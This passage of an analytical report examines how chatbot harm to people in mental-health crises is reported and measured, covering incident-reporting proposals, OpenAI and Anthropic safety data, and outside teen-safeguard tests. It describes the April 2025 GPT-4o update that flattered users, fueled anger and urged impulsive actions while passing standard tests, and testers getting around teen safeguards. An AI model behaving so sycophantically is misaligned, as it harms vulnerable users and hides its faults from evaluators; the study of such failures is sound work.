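Analysts often treat a ratio of 2 or more, based on at least three cases, as a reason to investigate. A chatbot with a high ratio might be worse at handling delusions, or a newspaper article about it might have prompted more reports. The ratio cannot show how common psychosis is among users, because it would be the same whether the chatbot had a million users or a billion.

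A rate also requires a measure of exposure. For cars, the Federal Highway Administration estimates that Americans drove about 3.2 trillion miles in 2023. Nearly 41,000 people died on the roads that year, or about 1.26 per 100 million miles. This calculation works because the count of deaths is nearly complete and the mileage comes from a separate source. Dividing voluntary reports by exposure gives only the rate at which people report harm.

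Exposure should be easier to measure for chatbots than for most drugs, since companies log every message. Suppose 20 million heavy users produced 120 reports of psychosis in a year and 780 million others produced 80. That would be one report per 167,000 heavy users and one per 9.75 million others. If the two groups' harms were equally likely to be reported, heavy users would be about 58 times as likely to have an episode, even if the regulator heard of only one case in 20. Researchers could learn almost nothing about this difference from the report counts without the usage figures. They would still have to rule out that people use chatbots more because they are becoming ill.

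### Proposals for chatbot reporting

JCOTS proposes that chatbot providers report adverse incidents, including inappropriate replies to people in crisis, to Virginia's mental health and public health departments. They would also have to send the state an annual summary of complaints and offer a clear way to report a harmful conversation.

The state would also collect data from its local public mental health agencies on crises associated with digital harms. This part of the plan is more promising because it does not depend on the companies. If clinicians asked every patient in crisis about chatbot use, they could find the man in the example even if he had no complaint. JCOTS would review the quality of all the reports after a year, so lawmakers could drop measures that nobody found useful.

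Reports from different companies would also need common definitions. Stanford Center for Digital Health's *AI Safety* summarizes a workshop of researchers, officials and company representatives that called for clearer categories of harm and more standardized measurement. Participants wanted to separate harmful outcomes from the mechanisms behind them. For example, a hospital admission is an outcome, while a chatbot's endorsement of a delusion is a possible mechanism. A form that recorded both would let a regulator count admissions without first deciding what caused them.

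The European Commission published a form for Article 55 reports on November 4, 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025). Under the Commission code behind the form, reports should cover the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model's relevant outputs and any related near misses, but not how many people were using the model or for how long. Adding those two figures would make the reports far more useful, because regulators could then compare reporting rates between models or over time.

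### Voluntary commitments

The code of practice is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Article 55 still binds companies that don't sign, but they have to show in some other way that they comply. The code's requirement to publish summaries covers safety frameworks and model reports but not incident reports, so a signatory could follow the code fully without telling the public about any harm to users.

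OpenAI loosened its criteria for calling the police after the Tumbler Ridge shooting. The new criteria concern users who may hurt others, so they would not lead to a report about a man whose delusions endangered only himself. OpenAI also has not promised to regularly update its prevalence figures.

JCOTS argues that voluntary commitments largely failed to prevent harm on social media, and that a lack of public data delayed action. The comparison with chatbots is imperfect because chatbot companies have already published some measurements that social media companies might have kept private. But chatbot companies can stop publishing whenever the results become embarrassing, which is a good reason to require them to publish at least the basic figures.

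### Objections

Reporting could expose private conversations. A chat log from a psychotic episode may include a patient's sexual history, accusations against relatives and medical details. Removing the name may not conceal the patient's identity if a local newspaper has covered the case. Users who expect a company to pass their chats to the government may also hide suicidal thoughts from the chatbot, or switch to one with weaker safeguards. But most reports would not need the full log. An age range, the outcome, the dates and the amount of use would be enough to count cases, and investigators could ask for consent to read more. SB 243 already bars personal information from the annual reports it requires.

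A badly chosen trigger for reporting could overwhelm a regulator with reports. If OpenAI had to report every user who showed signs of psychosis or mania, it would file about 560,000 reports a week, based on its 2025 estimate, or 29 million a year if the same user could be reported more than once. The FDA receives roughly 2 million reports a year about all drugs. A duty limited to deaths, hospital admissions and similar outcomes would produce far fewer reports, because a company would rarely learn of these outcomes.

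People may also treat reports as proof. During the COVID-19 pandemic, campaigners claimed that vaccines had caused the deaths listed in the US vaccine reporting system, although anyone could submit a report without establishing the cause. Chatbot reports would be open to the same mistake, particularly while lawsuits are under way. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm network Act legal, notes that the Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing, but questions whether this will hold in practice. Publishing the number of episodes expected by chance beside the number of reports would help, though some people would ignore it.

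The hardest objection to answer is that reporting can make companies look worse for searching carefully for harm. Suppose 100 users of one chatbot come to serious harm, and its maker finds and reports 50 of the cases. A rival's chatbot seriously harms 400 people, but the rival finds and reports only 20. The public would conclude that the safer chatbot was the more dangerous one. Crash reports have a milder version of this problem, since some manufacturers receive crash data automatically from their cars while others have to wait for a complaint.

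The EU code partly addresses this by directing companies to search outside sources, but it doesn't set a minimum standard for searching their own chats. Regulators could require every large company to use the same method to search the chats of a random sample of users, and to publish how many users it checked. They could also fine companies for failing to look and promise not to penalize them merely for finding cases. These searches would still miss people who stopped writing to the chatbot before they reached hospital, so regulators would also need reports from clinicians.

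## Before-and-after comparisons and tests of safeguards

Crediting safety work for the small number of documented harms requires evidence that chatbots now answer people in danger better than they used to, that a smaller share of users comes to serious harm, and that safety work caused the decline. There is good evidence that replies improved, at least in ChatGPT, but nobody appears to have measured whether that share fell.

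### OpenAI's results from October 2025

The strongest evidence concerns an update to GPT-5, ChatGPT's default model, that OpenAI released on October 3, 2025. OpenAI had trained the updated model to recognize distress, avoid affirming delusions and steer people toward human help. The company compared the updated model's replies with those of earlier models in three ways.

| Measure | Compared with | Suicide and self-harm | Psychosis and mania | Emotional reliance |
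|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undesired responses in live traffic | GPT-5, August version | 65% fewer | 65% fewer | About 80% fewer |
| Undesired responses, rated by clinicians | GPT-4o | 52% fewer | 39% fewer | 42% fewer |
| Replies that met OpenAI's standard, rated by software | GPT-5, August version | 91%, up from 77% | 92%, up from 27% | 97%, up from 50% |

The live-traffic figures matter most because they come from real users. OpenAI published only the relative change, so the number of undesired responses is unknown. But a 65% drop in their rate would also have reduced their number unless risky conversations nearly tripled in the seven weeks between the two versions, and ChatGPT was growing far more slowly than that. OpenAI was also adding other safeguards at the time, such as sending sensitive conversations to safer models, so the suicide figure reflects those changes as well as the new training.

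Psychiatrists and psychologists rated more than 1,800 replies to difficult conversations, some from the new GPT-5 and some from older models. They agreed on whether a reply was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from coin tosses. Random disagreement would make the improvement look smaller than it was. Suppose each clinician misjudges 15% of replies at random, so that two of them agree about 75% of the time. If undesired responses fell from 50% to 20%, the ratings would show a fall from 50% to 29%, a reduction of 42% instead of 60%.

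A bias that the clinicians share would be more serious. They came from the same network that helped OpenAI define good replies and wrote examples, so they may favor the style OpenAI trained the model to use.

The software scores come from more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each area. The share of replies on suicide and self-harm that failed dropped from 23% to 9%, or by about 60%. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives results for two narrower self-harm tests, in which failures fell by a little less than half. OpenAI also collected long conversations in which models were especially likely to fail, and estimated that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in them.

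OpenAI defined the standard and ran every test, but the gains were large in all three comparisons, so replies probably did improve.

### Why scores on hard cases are not failure rates

OpenAI builds these tests from conversations that its existing models handled badly, because two good models would be hard to tell apart on easy ones. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), the test conversations are typically very long and already contain bad replies from older models, which the new model has to recover from. Most real conversations about suicide are probably easier, so a score of 91% does not mean that ChatGPT fails 9% of suicidal users.

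OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports how often the model broke the company's harassment policy on hard cases and in an estimate of ordinary use. On hard cases, the rate was 17.8%. To estimate the rate in ordinary use, OpenAI had GPT-5.5 rewrite the last reply in each of a broadly representative set of recent conversations, then used software to label the results. About 0.056% of these replies appeared to break the policy. That rate is roughly 300 times lower, partly because most ordinary conversations have nothing to do with harassment. Neither figure gives the failure rate for ordinary conversations in which harassment does come up. Estimating harm related to suicide would require the equivalent rate for conversations about suicide.

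Tests built from past failures also make newer models look better than they are. If a teacher sets an exam from the questions one student got wrong, a classmate of equal ability will probably do better, because her weak spots are different. The August model's score of 27% on psychosis and mania may partly reflect this effect. The live-traffic comparison should be less affected, which is another reason to give it more weight.

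### Models released since October 2025

Later models have not improved steadily. GPT-5.1 Instant, released in November 2025, did slightly worse than the October model on hard cases involving psychosis, mania and emotional reliance, but better than the August model. OpenAI also tested it with a small share of live users. Undesired responses were slightly less common for mental health, slightly more common for emotional reliance and about as common for suicide, but none of these results was statistically clear.

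Small live tests can't show whether one model is safer than another because failures are so rare. OpenAI estimated that about 1 message in 2,000 shows signs of suicidal thinking. If a chatbot answers 10% of those badly, a million messages produce about 50 bad replies. Two equally safe models could easily produce 43 and 57 by chance, which would look like an increase of about a third.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) compares four models in simulated conversations, in which software plays a difficult user and adapts to each reply. The table shows the share of replies that followed OpenAI's policy.

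| Model | Self-harm | Mental health | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 84.2% | 81.8% | 97.6% |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 97.6% | 100% | 99.2% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 92.4% | 100% | 99.5% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 91.3% | 99.9% | 96.3% |

On self-harm, the share of replies that broke the policy fell from 15.8% to 2.4%, then rose to 8.7%. Anyone who had checked the results only up to GPT-5.2 would have thought the problem was nearly solved. OpenAI, however, considers GPT-5.5 Instant largely comparable to GPT-5.3 Instant, and saw no increase in undesirable responses when it tried the model with users. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT 5.5*, saw no improvement in the main GPT-5.5 model on such tests either, and pointed out that they check only for policy violations. A reply that follows the policy can still be of little use to someone in crisis.

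In May 2026 OpenAI updated ChatGPT to recognize danger that emerges gradually, partly by using its notes on earlier conversations. OpenAI reported that in long test conversations, safe responses rose by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases of harm to others. When the warning signs were spread over several conversations, safe responses from GPT-5.5 Instant rose by 39% and 52%, respectively.

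OpenAI didn't give the starting rates, but a rate that rises by half without passing 100% must have started at 67% or lower. So before the update, ChatGPT failed at least a third of the long suicide and self-harm tests, even though OpenAI had reported over 95% reliability in long conversations seven months earlier. The tests were different, so this doesn't necessarily mean that ChatGPT had got worse, but a score is hard to interpret without knowing which conversations went into the test.

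OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that Astra did significantly better than GPT-5.6 Sol in conversations where the signs of self-harm or violence are ambiguous. Astra also scored higher in all six categories of tests for users under 18, including self-harm and eating disorders.

### An estimate for the United States

The number of bad replies can grow even while the failure rate falls, if use grows fast enough. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that US conversations about suicidal thoughts or self-harm tripled between 2024 and 2025, while the number of bad replies grew by two thirds.

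They estimated that about 34 million Americans used a chatbot each week in January 2024, and 243 million in December 2025. They assumed that 0.15% of these people had a risky conversation in any given week, which is OpenAI's October 2025 figure for suicidal planning or intent. For December 2025, that gives about 365,000 risky conversations a week.

They then assumed that chatbots failed in 60% of these conversations until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October on, based on OpenAI's results for its successive default models. The table is a rough reconstruction that assumes steady growth in users within each year.

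| Period | Risky conversations | Assumed failure rate | Conversations with a bad response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 4.0 million | 60% | 2.4 million |
| January–July 2025 | 5.3 million | 60% | 3.2 million |
| August–September 2025 | 2.5 million | 20% | 0.5 million |
| October–December 2025 | 4.4 million | 8% | 0.4 million |

The total number of bad responses grew in 2025 as a whole, but on these assumptions the monthly count peaked at about 640,000 in July and then averaged about 120,000 from October, well below the 2024 average of 200,000. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect a rise and reversal within a year, though their own inputs imply one in 2025.

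The failure rates are the weakest input because they come from OpenAI's hard cases. If the true rates were a tenth as high in both years, there would have been 240,000 bad responses in 2024 and 400,000 in 2025, and the failure rate would still have fallen by nearly half. But the trend is reliable only if the hard cases inflate every model's failure rate by the same proportion, and they probably don't, because they were built from older models' mistakes.

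The assumed rates also fit poorly with the clinicians' ratings. A drop from 60% to 8% is an 87% reduction, but the clinicians found 52% fewer undesired responses on suicide and self-harm from the October model than from GPT-4o. If the October model failed 8% of the time, a 52% reduction means GPT-4o failed about 17% of the time. With 17% instead of 60%, the overall failure rate falls only from 17% in 2024 to 14% in 2025, and the number of bad responses more than doubles.

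Applying ChatGPT's results to every chatbot is also risky because its share of users fell from around 80% to around 60% over the two years. If all other chatbots had still failed 60% of the time in December 2025, the combined failure rate would have been about 29% instead of 8%. Other companies may have improved as much as OpenAI did, but Google had published no comparable figures for Gemini by May 2026. Character.AI, which is popular with teenagers, grew from 28 million monthly users to 45 million.

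The estimated number of risky conversations tripled only because the number of users tripled, since the estimate applies the same 0.15% rate to both years. If people in crisis became more willing to confide in chatbots, the real increase was larger.

Mengesha and colleagues estimated about a 10% chance that harm per use was rising and about a 32% chance that the data could not show whether it was rising or falling. They describe falling harm per use, while use grows, as a sign that safeguards are working. That is a reasonable interpretation of the replies, but the calculation does not cover serious harm.

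### A different trend at Anthropic

Anthropic's data on Claude show the opposite trend. Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose over the period, with a sharp increase around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. Signs that users had adopted false beliefs or regretted their actions also became more common that summer, then less common at the end of the period.

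Conversations on high-risk subjects became more frequent, but that can't fully explain the increase, because the rate also rose within those subjects. The sharp increase came soon after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. Sharma and colleagues did not attribute it to the new models, partly because the rate climbed over several months instead of jumping at release.

The increase may also reflect a change in who rated conversations and why. Suppose 1,000 rated conversations a month include 50 with disempowerment potential and 500 complaints about failed tasks. If a more capable model cuts the complaints to 200, the share with disempowerment potential rises from 5% to about 7%, although the number stays at 50. Users may also have become more comfortable telling Claude about their troubles.

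OpenAI and Anthropic studied different chatbots, but their findings could both be true even of the same one. OpenAI measured how well ChatGPT answered people who already showed signs of distress. Disempowerment potential also depends on what users ask for, so it can rise if more people let a chatbot make decisions about their relationships, even while its replies to suicidal users improve. Anthropic's result is weak evidence that Claude became more dangerous, but it is a good reason not to assume that every risk was shrinking in 2025.

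### Outside tests of teen safeguards

Outside tests are harder for a company to tailor to its own strengths, but few can be compared over time. Education Week (2025) reported in August that researchers posing as teenagers had easily gotten around ChatGPT's safeguards. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2025), published in November, found that chatbots often gave appropriate replies in brief exchanges but did far worse in long ones. The two projects used different methods, so we can't tell from them whether ChatGPT improved in between.

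The Youth AI Safety Institute used a better study design to test ChatGPT for Teens. Its testers ran a set of prompts in July and early August 2026, then ran the same prompts on the same kinds of accounts after the launch on August 18.

The results were mixed. Tom Siegel, the institute's head, said in NPR's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026) that answers in crisis situations were generally shorter and had "better substance". ChatGPT also refused explicit sexual role-play. Fried reported in *Not safe for kids* (2026) that it generally did not give instructions that would facilitate suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. But it missed many crisis referrals and fell below the institute's 95% pass mark on three of five severe harms. The institute says some protections got worse after the launch.

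Some of the missed referrals may be matters of opinion, since OpenAI's own clinicians disagreed about roughly a quarter of replies. *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reports the most quoted result, that the system alerted parents only twice. But testers sent many of the 450 prompts from the same accounts, and OpenAI promises alerts only in "limited high-risk situations", so there were fewer than 450 separate chances for an alert.

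OpenAI says the alerts were missing because linking parent and teen accounts takes hours, which is plausible for accounts linked shortly before the tests. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* notes that the Family Online Safety Institute had found delayed enforcement in OpenAI's earlier parental controls in November 2025. But a family that sets up alerts because a child is in crisis would be unprotected for those hours.

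OpenAI also told Fried that its larger-scale data showed ChatGPT displaying hotline information to under-18 users more often during the period. More referrals would not necessarily mean that ChatGPT missed fewer crises, since more teenagers may have been using it or more of them may have been in distress. The share of teen crisis conversations in which ChatGPT displayed a hotline, measured before and after the launch, would be much better evidence.

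### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Training can also make a chatbot worse. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT more sycophantic. OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that, besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One rewarded the model during training for replies like those users had given a thumbs-up, and users sometimes prefer agreement. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main training signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Sharma and colleagues found that users rated conversations with disempowerment potential more favorably than average, which suggests that this is a general hazard of training on approval.

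OpenAI's checks did not stop the release. The model did well on the standard tests, but none of them measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers said that its behavior "felt" slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the users' opinion. By Sunday, April 27, the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night and began a full withdrawal the next day, which took about 24 hours. It later added tests for sycophancy and committed to treat such faults as grounds for blocking a launch.

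ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If a few training changes could make it noticeably worse for so many people within days, safety training could plausibly make it much better. But the episode also weakens the case for relying on test scores, because a model can pass every test while getting worse in a way nobody thought to measure.

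Withdrawing the update restored an earlier version of GPT-4o, which had its own faults. Most of the delusional users' chats that Moore and colleagues studied were with GPT-4o, and the update was live for only a few days. Withdrawing it therefore undid a recent deterioration but probably left much of the older problem in place.

Nobody knows how many people the update harmed. At the background rate assumed earlier, about 340 of 500 million users would have a first psychotic episode on any given day. If the update raised that number by 10% for four days, it caused about 140 extra episodes worldwide. A change of that size is far too small to show up in hospital statistics, whether an update causes the episodes or a safeguard prevents them.

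### From better replies to less harm

The amount of harm that better replies would prevent depends on how much of the harm bad replies caused. Suppose half of attributable harm came from undesired responses and half from months of conversations that each looked acceptable. Cutting undesired responses by 65% would then prevent about a third of the harm. The benefit would be smaller if the remaining failures mainly affected the most vulnerable users, and larger if good replies also persuaded people to seek help they would otherwise have avoided.

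The improved model had been out for only 11 days when Altman wrote, on October 14, 2025, that OpenAI had been able to mitigate the serious mental health issues. That was long enough to see better replies, but too short to learn whether fewer people were dying or going to hospital.

The evidence that newer models caused the change is also much stronger for replies than for harm. When old and new models answer the same test conversations, the difference in their scores comes from the models. Harm per user could fall for other reasons, such as press coverage making families more watchful or newer users being less likely to be in crisis.

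A randomized rollout would distinguish between these explanations. OpenAI could give a new safeguard to randomly chosen users a few weeks before the rest and, with users' consent, compare the two groups' hospital admissions using health records. Because serious harm is rare, the study would need to include very large groups or, more practically, focus on users who had already shown signs of crisis.

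It would be hard to justify withholding a safeguard that probably works just to run an experiment. But companies often release features gradually anyway, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT for Teens. If OpenAI had chosen at random which teenagers got the new version first, researchers could have compared them with those still waiting, without delaying anyone's protection further.
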